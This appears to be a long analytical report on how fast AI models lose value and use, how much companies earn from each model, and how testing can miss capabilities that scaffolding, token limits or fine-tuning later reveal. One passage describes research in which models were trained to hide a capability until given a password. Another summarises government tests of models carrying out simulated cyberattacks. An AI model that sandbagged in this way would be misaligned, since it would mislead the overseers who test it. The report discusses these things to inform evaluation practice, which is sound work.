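| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 75% |
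| Cost per completed task | $0.40 | $0.40 |

The price per token has fallen by 80 per cent, but a completed task costs the same because the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers. A task can also become cheaper without a change in the token price, if a model needs fewer tokens or fewer attempts. The formula leaves out the cost of finding and correcting failures, which is lower for a more reliable model.

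Cheaper tokens may encourage people to use more of them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models software companies that respond to lower prices by building agents that reason for longer, remember more and use more tools. In the paper's simulation, halving the price per token raises total spending on tokens. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement of what companies have done.

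### A formula for lost value

Zhang and Zhang also calculate how fast a model loses value if its developer stops improving it. In the main version of their simulation, four companies compete, and each one's market share depends on how capable and how expensive its model is compared with the others:

market share = (capability^2.5 × e^(−price)) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity for all four models)

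Four equally capable models at the same price each get 25 per cent of the market. If three of them become 10 per cent more capable and the fourth doesn't change, the fourth's share falls to 20.8 per cent, a loss of about a sixth.

The yearly loss of value, or depreciation, then has three parts:

depreciation rate = base rate + sensitivity × frontier growth + 0.6 × gap behind the leader

The base rate of 0.08 covers wear on the servers and upkeep of the code. Frontier growth is 0.10 a year. The sensitivity, here 1.5, is how strongly a model's value responds to that growth, and it is higher when customers switch easily or there are more competitors. If a company has only just stopped improving the leading model, the model has not yet fallen behind, so its total depreciation rate is 0.08 + 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.23, or 23 per cent a year.

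Zhang and Zhang's depreciation rate of 23 per cent a year is continuous, so a model loses half its value in ln 2 ÷ 0.23, or 3.0 years. If the model instead lost 23 per cent of its remaining value once a year, the half-life would be ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.77, or about 2.7 years.

Both figures leave out the last term of the formula. Once the company stops, the gap grows by about 0.10 a year, which adds 6 percentage points to the depreciation rate each year and shortens the half-life to 2.3 years.

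The sensitivity of 1.5 is also doubtful. Zhang and Zhang derive a formula for it, 1 + 2.5 × (1 − 1/4), which gives about 2.9. They round this to 2.8 when they describe the simulation setup. The value 1.5 appears later, when they compare the simulation with the theory, and it isn't in either of their parameter lists.

| Assumptions | Depreciation rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 1.5, loss once a year | 23% | 2.7 years |
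| Sensitivity 1.5, continuous loss | 23% | 3.0 years |
| Sensitivity 1.5, continuous loss and a growing gap | 23%, rising by 6 points a year | 2.3 years |
| Sensitivity 2.8, continuous loss | 36% | 1.9 years |

These half-lives come from a simulation with parameters that Zhang and Zhang chose, not from sales estimates. They took the base rate from a five-year schedule for writing off chips, and frontier growth from Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and gains in algorithms. They say they fitted some other parameters, such as older models' loss of market share, to market data, but they show none of that data.

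They report that the simulation reproduces the 23 per cent annual decline, but it runs on the same equations, so the match isn't independent evidence. That rate also conflicts with their report that the company that stopped improving lost nearly all of its 25 per cent market share within three years. A decline of 23 per cent a year would have left it with about half of that share.

The ECI can't provide the missing measurement of frontier growth, because the formula needs a percentage and the ECI's zero point is arbitrary. A gain of 14 points a year therefore can't be converted into 10 per cent or any other rate. The formula still explains clearly why an unchanged model loses value, but it doesn't establish how fast.

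### When an older model is good enough

Contrary to Zhang and Zhang's assumption, many customers don't benefit from a more capable model, because their work needs only a certain level of ability. A company that uses a model to copy dates from invoices gains almost nothing from one that can also prove theorems.

Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into an expected score on each benchmark. These curves show when a gap in ECI matters. The next table applies Epoch AI's formula to two invented benchmarks, both with the same slope as ARC-AGI.

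| | GPT-5 (ECI 150) | GPT-5.5 Pro (ECI 161.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark (difficulty 130) | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Hard benchmark (difficulty 155) | 26% | 79% |

The same 11.3-point gap corresponds to about 1 percentage point on the easy benchmark and 53 on the hard one. Someone whose work resembles the easy benchmark can ignore the change in the leading model.

Llama 4 Maverick, which Böhlen and Krishna used for their art project on mines, has an ECI of 133. That was 28 points below the frontier in June 2026, or about two years of progress, but the model was still good enough for their purpose. They had to convert some of the satellite measurements first, because Maverick accepts only ordinary colour images, and they warn that an older model won't be good enough for every task.

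A customer can check whether an older model is still useful to them by running it on a fixed set of their own tasks and recording how many it completes and what each completed task costs. Neither the ECI nor time at the top measures this. If the insurer needs only 95 letters in 100 sorted correctly, its old model is still good enough, and the rival's 98 is no reason to switch. The rival's lower price might be, if it saves more than the cost of switching. How long customers keep a model depends on switching costs as well as on the models.

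In some work, the standard a model must meet rises as opponents adopt newer models. A model that checks software for security faults may find as many as it did at release, but that is no longer enough if attackers have a model that finds the faults it misses.

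## How long models stay in use and earn revenue

A benchmark can show that a model has fallen behind, but not whether people have stopped using it. Measuring that takes a record of use over time, such as the number of requests, the money customers spend or the number of scientific papers that rely on the model. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, proposes two measures that work with any such record:

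time to peak = the model's age when its use is highest

lifespan = the length of the unbroken period around the peak in which use is at least θ × peak use

The fraction θ is normally 0.5, so a model's lifespan ends when its use falls below half its peak. The figures below are for an invented model.

| Age in years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that use the model | 10 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 45 | 20 |

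The time to peak is 3 years, and half of the peak is 50 papers. If we draw straight lines between the yearly figures, use rises above 50 papers at an age of 1.25 years and drops below 50 at 4.8 years, so the lifespan is about 3.5 years. A model with ten times as many papers in every year would have the same lifespan, because lifespan is measured relative to each model's own peak. A model can still have thousands of users when its lifespan ends.

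### Telling use from mention

Trišović applied these measures to 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023 and to 108,514 papers that cite them. Many papers cite a model only as background, so counting citations would overstate its use. She used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge from the text around each citation whether the researchers had only mentioned the cited model, used it unchanged or trained it further. The last two count as adoption if the model was part of the method that produced the result, which excludes help with writing. In 22,504 of the papers, about a fifth, the researchers had adopted a model.

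In a sample that people had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 mini found only 57.6 per cent of the real cases of adoption and had a false positive rate of 6.0 per cent. A single sentence is enough to count a paper as an adopter, so a paper with more background sentences is more likely to be counted wrongly. If the mistakes were independent, a paper with ten background sentences would have a 1 − 0.94^10 = 46 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Trišović estimates how many papers this affects and subtracts them. The missed cases do less harm, because if GPT-4.1 mini misses the same share every year, the whole curve is lower but still peaks at the same time and has the same width.

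The sample includes GPT-3 and GPT-4, but 53 of the 55 models in Trišović's comparison of open and closed models are open. Scientists can keep using an open model as long as they like, so retirement dates explain little of the decline she finds. The results are weak evidence about closed commercial models, because the comparison has so few, and about any model released after 2023, because she required at least three years of data.

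### The rise and fall of use

Trišović fitted a curve to the use of each model, with use expressed as a share of the model's own peak:

use = a + b × age + c × age²

If c is negative, use rises, peaks at an age of −b ÷ 2c and then falls. She also fitted a single curve to each year's releases. For the 2023 releases, b is 1.38 and c is −0.45, so use peaked at an age of 1.38 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.5 years. The last column of the table gives the midpoint of the period with data, treating each year's papers as if they all appeared in the middle of the year.

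| Release year | Models | Years of data | Age at peak | Middle of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Comparing individual models, Trišović found that time to peak was 27 per cent shorter and lifespan 23 per cent shorter with each later release year. The curves for whole release years imply lifespans of roughly six years for the 2019 models and two years for the 2023 models, if each curve peaks at 100 per cent.

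A single curve fitted to all the models peaks 3.6 years after release, and Trišović confirmed with two tests that use falls afterwards. This finding mostly applies to older models, because only those released from 2019 to 2021 were old enough to have data from after the peak. The 2019 models account for 39 of those 57 data points.

### Is the shortening real?

The table above shows earlier peaks with each release year, but this may be because newer models have been observed for less time. The data cover 2019 models up to age six and a half, but 2023 models only up to two and a half. For every release year, the peak falls within half a year of the midpoint of the period covered. Trišović excludes models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, so recent release years can contribute only early peaks.

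She excluded only three models for this reason, which suggests the effect is small. But her test can miss models whose use is still rising. Suppose 20 papers used a 2023 model in its first year, 85 in its second and 100 in its third. Its use has risen every year, but a curve through the three points peaks at 2.3 years, just before the data end, so the model counts as having peaked.

Trişović's main check is to exclude the youngest models and see whether the shortening persists. She argues that if missing data had caused it, the rate would fall close to zero. Instead, it falls from 27 to 18 per cent.

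That argument doesn't work, because the remaining models still have records of different lengths. The last column below shows the result if every model's peak fell in the middle of its data, whatever scientists had really done.

| Minimum age in 2025 | Release years included | Shortening per year in the study | Shortening if every peak fell in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2019–2023 | 27% | 19% |
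| 3 years | 2019–2022 | 24% | 17% |
| 4 years | 2019–2021 | 18% | 15% |

A pure artefact of the data would therefore produce a shortening of 15 to 19 per cent a year, which would still appear after this check. The study's figures are higher in every row, but by less than 3 percentage points in the last.

Trišović also varied the fraction θ from 0.3 to 0.7 and found almost the same yearly shortening of lifespan, between 22 and 23 per cent. The algebra of the curve nearly guarantees this result:

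lifespan = 2 × √((1 − θ) × height of the peak ÷ size of c)

Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies every model's lifespan by the same factor, √(0.7 ÷ 0.5) = 1.18, so the percentage difference between old and new models can't change. Her other checks were to use a more flexible curve, to keep only one model from each family, and to allow for model size. The results barely changed, but these checks all use the same records of unequal length.

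Comparing models at the same age gives better evidence. At two and a half years, the fitted curves for models from 2019, 2020 and 2021 were still rising, while those for 2022 and 2023 were already falling. Missing later years can't easily explain this difference, but slow indexing could explain some of it. Trišović took her data from a February 2026 copy of the database, which may have lacked some papers from late 2025. That would lower the figure for the last year of every record, which is a third of the data for a 2023 model but only a seventh for a 2019 model. Scientists have probably been moving on from models sooner, but the 27 per cent figure is too uncertain to use for predicting how long a new model will last.

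Trišović also concludes that release year matters far more for a model's lifespan than size, design or openness do. Release year and size together account for 92 per cent of the variation in lifespan. But release year also determines how many years of data exist for a model, so part of the apparent importance of release year may come from the same problem.

In 2025, nine of the models released before 2022 still had more than half of their peak use. RoBERTa Large, a 2019 model that classifies text, was at 79 per cent of its peak, and GPT-2 was at 78 per cent. Their real use may be higher, because scientists sometimes stop citing a tool once it has become standard.

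### Revenue from the newest models

Sales are a more direct measure for commercial models. Model versions that Anthropic had released in the six months to September 30 brought in over 80 per cent of its revenue from July to September 2026. OnlyCFO (2026), a newsletter on company finance, quotes this figure from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October 26 prospectus for its first public sale of shares.

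It would be easy to conclude that customers abandon a Claude model within six months. But a fast-growing company would report a high share even if every old model kept all of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI (2026), another newsletter. It was $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). All of the first-quarter revenue came from versions released before April. If those versions had gone on earning $4.7 billion a quarter and newer ones had earned the rest, the newer versions' share would have been:

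(16.96 − 4.7) ÷ 16.96 = 72 per cent

Growth can therefore account for most of the 80 per cent. The next table shows the same calculation for other growth rates, again assuming that the old versions lose nothing.

| Growth in revenue over two quarters | Share from versions less than six months old |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 260% (Anthropic) | 72% |

However, the older versions lost revenue. If newer ones brought in over 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue, older ones earned less than $3.4 billion, at least 28 per cent below the first quarter's $4.7 billion. The fall may be much larger, because "over 80 per cent" could mean 95, and the older versions may have earned more in the second quarter than in the first.

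Frequent releases also raise the share of revenue that comes from recent versions. Suppose a company replaces its model with a slightly improved version every three months and moves all its customers over, as it can in an app. Versions less than six months old will always bring in all of its revenue, even if no customer ever chooses to switch. If the company released the same improvements once a year, the share would be zero for half of each year.

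Although a Claude version may have a short life, the customers who use it often stay with Anthropic and spend more on the next one. The company's prospectus gives a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains this as a group of customers who spent $100 a year ago and now spend about $900, after subtracting those who cut back or left. The figure excludes Claude Pro and Max subscribers.

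### Spending on each Claude model

The prospectus figure combines all the older versions. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) gives a breakdown by model for July 2026. The breakdown comes from Ramp, a business payment card company that estimates AI use from the bills of 70,000 businesses.

| Claude model | Share of spending on Anthropic's models |
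|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
| Opus 5 | 3.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% |
| Not listed | 37.0% |

The ten listed models account for only 63 per cent of spending. The five with version numbers of 4.6 or lower account for 18.2 per cent, but their share would be 55.2 per cent if all the unlisted spending also went to old versions. Ramp's figures are therefore compatible with the prospectus but can't confirm it. They also cover only one month and one group of companies, while much of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

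Customers spent four times as much on Opus 4.6 as on Opus 4.7, its direct successor, so use did not simply decline with age. This may be because customers who like to upgrade had already moved to Opus 4.8, while those who had built something on Opus 4.6 saw no need to change.

Opus 5's 3.5 per cent share of spending in the table comes from only 8 of the month's 31 days, because Anthropic released it on July 24. If total spending was the same every day, Opus 5 took about 14 per cent of spending on those days (3.5 × 31 ÷ 8). A late release does not explain Fable 5's low share, and Willison thinks its price has put customers off. A company's most capable model may never become its main source of income.

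Shares of use and spending can also differ within the same market. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. A model's measured lifespan may therefore depend on whether use is counted in tokens or dollars, especially if the model's price changes.

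### Whether a model repays its cost

A developer can judge whether a model was worth making by comparing what it earned over its whole life with what it cost to develop:

lifetime profit = total revenue − total cost of serving customers − development cost

Serving costs are mainly the chips and electricity that answer requests. The invented model below cost $800 million to develop.

| Quarter after release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
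|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200m | $500m | $600m | $400m | $200m | $100m |
| Serving cost | $120m | $250m | $270m | $180m | $90m | $50m |
| Left over | $80m | $250m | $330m | $220m | $110m | $50m |
| Left over so far | $80m | $330m | $660m | $880m | $990m | $1,040m |

The model repays its development cost in the fourth quarter and makes a profit of $240 million by the end of the sixth. Revenue drops below half of its peak after the fourth quarter, so the last two quarters fall outside the model's lifespan. They still bring in $160 million, two-thirds of the profit. If a rival had taken all the customers after the third quarter, the developer would have lost $140 million.

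A company's yearly accounts don't show whether an individual model makes money, because they combine the income from current models with the cost of developing the next ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore treats each model as a separate business. Suppose each model costs three times as much as the one before and earns back twice its cost in the following year. Each model is then profitable, but the company loses money every year because it spends more on the next model than it earns from the current one.

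| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left over after serving customers | $0 | $2bn (model A) | $6bn (model B) |
| Spent on development | $1bn (model A) | $3bn (model B) | $9bn (model C) |
| The company's result | −$1bn | −$1bn | −$3bn |

Models A and B make profits of $1 billion and $3 billion, but the company loses more money every year. The health of the business depends on model C. If C also earns back twice its cost, the company will have $18 billion to spend in year 4. If C fails, the company loses $9 billion, more than twice what A and B made together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the prospectus warns that no given training run is guaranteed to succeed.

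Anthropic's accounts look better than the invented company's. From January to September 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and operating expenses of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Revenue from its current models covered nearly all of those expenses, including work on their successors. If the successors cost more to develop than the current models did, the current models as a group have probably earned back their development costs, though the totals don't show which individual models did.

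Computing costs have also fallen relative to sales. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs equalled 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201 per cent a year earlier. These costs cover both developing and running models, so they aren't the same as the serving cost in the formula.

### Research that outlives the model

The main objection to treating a model as a separate business is that much of the research behind it also helps later models. A better training method or cleaner dataset, for example, remains useful after customers stop using the model. A developer must decide how much of the cost of this research to charge to each model, and that decision can determine whether a model shows a profit or a loss.

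Suppose a company spends $4 billion on research and $1 billion on the final training of a model, which then earns $3 billion after serving costs.

| Research charged to this model | Result for the model |
|---|---|
| All $4bn | −$2bn |
| A quarter, because three later models will also use it | +$1bn |
| None | +$2bn |

The middle row seems fairest, but it depends on a guess about models that don't exist yet. The same reasoning also applies to earlier models, because this one probably benefited from research that the company charged to them.

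OnlyCFO raises a different concern about how Anthropic reports its costs. Like most software companies, Anthropic counts development as research spending and leaves it out of its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. That makes sense for a program that sells for years after it is written, but less so if 80 per cent of revenue comes from versions less than six months old, because the company may have to keep developing new ones just to keep its customers. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 would be about 55.5 per cent if it included half of the research spending, though the newsletter says the choice of half is arbitrary.

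If research carries over to later models, a single model should bear less of the research cost. But if revenue disappears without a constant supply of successors, research is partly a cost of today's sales, and a company that stops paying for it can't rely on its existing models for revenue for long.

Chips stay useful longer than the models that run on them. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on contracts, almost all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic manages this capacity as a single pool, so the same chips can serve a new model when customers leave an old one. It can therefore afford a short life for each model if customers move to the next Claude. If they move to another company, Anthropic still has to pay for the chips, and OnlyCFO notes that customers can cut their spending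 much faster than Anthropic can cut its commitments.

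## Capability added to or discovered in a model after release

A model can do more a year after release than its developer found in its first tests, as the invented model Heron did once it had better scaffolding. Such an improvement can have three causes.

| Cause | Weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Change | A developer trains a chatbot to reason at length before it answers |
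| Better tools or prompts, or more computation per answer | Stay the same | A user connects a chatbot to a calculator |
| A capability that the first tests missed | Stay the same | Testers stop a model after an hour, but it would have solved the problem in three |

When a model shows a new capability but its weights haven't changed, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a new method or an oversight in the original tests. Checking whether the method existed at the time of testing helps. Testers couldn't have used scaffolding that nobody had invented yet, but they could have given the model three hours to work on a task.

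Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line, and several copies of a model that criticise each other's work. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a test and the score it gets with the best techniques available.

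The size of this gap is usually unknown, because nobody knows the most a model can do. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers avoided this problem by training models to hide a capability until they received a password. They then tried to bring out the capability without the password, and fine-tuning worked best. People who can fine-tune a model, including anyone with an open-weight model, may therefore find abilities that careful prompting misses.

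### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare enhancements that improve scores on different tests. Ten extra points in mathematics may be a bigger achievement than ten extra points in general knowledge, or a smaller one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into a common unit, the extra training computation that would have had the same effect:

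1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model whose makers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model without these tools, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those tests was at least:

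(3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model that took seven times as much computation, so the gain there was more than 7. Its translation tool did not make it better at translation, which is a gain of 1. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough because Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in design and training data as well as size.

Teaching Toolformer to use tools took about 0.1 per cent of the computation used in its original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, and 0.1 per cent of that is $50,000, so many more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

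Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Ask the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries several approaches and learns from its failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
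| Choosing between solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training. This figure excludes labour. One method used almost no extra computation but needed people to check 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take thousands of hours.

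The largest gains are the least trustworthy. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has a gain of more than 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred its answers. But OpenAI had trained it to produce answers that people prefer, and it showed no gain on many other language tests. For one mathematics test, a rough projection gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues call implausible. The gain can become enormous when larger models do hardly any better on a test than smaller ones, because then no realistic amount of training would match even a modest improvement.

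The gain can also depend on the model's size. In the next table, which uses invented figures, an enhancement does nothing for the smallest model but helps larger ones.

| Training computation | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the enhancement | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Score with the enhancement | 40 | 60 | 80 | – |

With 100 units of computation, the enhanced model scores 80. A model without the enhancement would need 1,000 units to reach that score, so the gain is 10 by Davidson and colleagues' definition. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain by how much computation a better method saves. A score of 60 takes 32 units with the enhancement and 100 without it, so by this definition the gain is only about 3. Both figures are correct, so a published gain means little without its definition and the size of the model.

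Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the measure to a later enhancement, training a model to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first such model, and GPT-4o was probably its starting point. Epoch AI plotted the scores of OpenAI's models against their training computation and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several tests and models, the gain ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The extra training probably added less than 20 per cent to the computation.

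Further training and more computation per answer both contributed to this gain. Epoch AI attributes about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to each, assuming the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. Customers who stayed on an old snapshot of GPT-4o got none of the benefit, because the extra training produced a different set of weights.

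Epoch AI couldn't make the same estimate for Google's Gemini models because it didn't know how much computation had gone into them. Success rates are easier to measure, and recent studies of elicitation mostly report them.

### How much a test can miss

METR (2024) measured how much its staff could improve GPT-4's performance on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple website. The version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions completed 5 per cent of them, and the June 2023 version completed 30 per cent. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two publicly available agents did worse than METR's simplest one, so scaffolding can also make a model perform below its abilities.

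METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. A later experiment suggests the same. Many people suspected that METR's scaffolding held models back compared with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares how long a task each combination of model and scaffolding can complete.

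METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results to see how often each agent came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's scaffolding in 50.7 per cent of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, while Codex did so in only 14.5 per cent with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex may do better when a person is working with them. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, although no user was present to respond.

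AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its hacking tasks only when AISI let them work for longer, by raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60, so a criminal could easily afford to try.

Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 points, a twentyfold increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (about 4.3 doublings) adds about 22 points. Another 22 points would take another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens. Testers therefore can't be sure of finding everything a model can do just by raising the limit.

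A low token limit lowers scores most on long tasks, because these need the most tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon in hacking rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The 14 hours is partly a projection, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours. Newer models also gained more from a higher limit than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

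These results may be consistent with METR's. When METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed. AISI's programming scores rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so most of the gain may already have come within METR's starting limit. The benefit also depends on the subject, as extra tokens made little difference on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

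Some of AISI's gains depend on feedback that users may not have. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version was told after each answer whether it was right. This is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. But a patient who asks for a diagnosis can't tell the model which of its first 50 guesses were wrong. McFadyen and colleagues also ran their main tests without this feedback, which is closer to uses like diagnosis.

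### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and goals for themselves. The score depends on how few moves they need compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness (the scaffolding that testers put around a model) and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

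ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses its Standard harness for every developer's models. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (rounded cost) | Provider Adapter harness (rounded cost) |
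|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both harnesses use the same level, the gap between them is 36 points at max and 45 at high. Unlike most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey, the higher-scoring harness also cost less, probably because Astra didn't have to work out the game again before each move.

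OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The original harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so Sol already had an ability that the test had not measured. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

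Both scores measure Astra's weights together with a harness, because the weights can't play a game without one. The 99.9 per cent score better shows what people can get from Astra on these games, because OpenAI offers these features to its customers. A safety tester should also prefer it, since an attacker has no reason to choose the worse set-up. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under equal conditions. It also shows that Astra does much worse when it must rely on its own notes.

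People often confused the effect of a harness with the effect of a model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7 per cent. Astra was still far better, but the comparison combined the effects of new weights and a different harness.

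Even a perfect score would measure performance only on this kind of game. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

### Two checkpoints with one name

Astra's two scores came from one model, but scores reported under one name can also come from different weights. AISI tested two checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release.

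One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to an AISI passage quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no previous model, including the earlier Mythos, had solved it.

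A newer checkpoint normally has different weights, so these results don't show that the first one had hidden abilities. Somebody who knew only the name might mistake them for new abilities discovered in a model testers already had.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones precisely. The two checkpoints succeeded nine times in total, and if they were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of those successes about 18 per cent of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. To measure what the new weights contributed, testers would need to run both checkpoints many times with the same scaffolding and token limit.

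### The case for a safety buffer

Because tests can't cover methods that people invent later, Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a minimum. They also suggest a safety buffer, which means that protections start before a model reaches the dangerous level:

level at which protections start = dangerous level − largest gain expected before the next test

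Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it completed 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The developer expects new methods to add at most 20 percentage points before the next test, so it applies protections to any model that scores 40 per cent or more. A model that scores 45 per cent gets these protections even though it isn't dangerous yet.

Anthropic's 2023 policy created a buffer by setting a low bar for passing its tests of dangerous abilities. According to Davidson and colleagues, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore trigger protections with an average success rate of only 5 per cent, if it succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts on half of the tasks and failed every attempt on the rest.

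A low token limit in testing could use up much of this buffer, even though it seems very cautious. AISI warns that a model with a success rate of 5 per cent at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. The buffer would then have to cover existing capability that the test missed, as well as the future inventions it was meant for.

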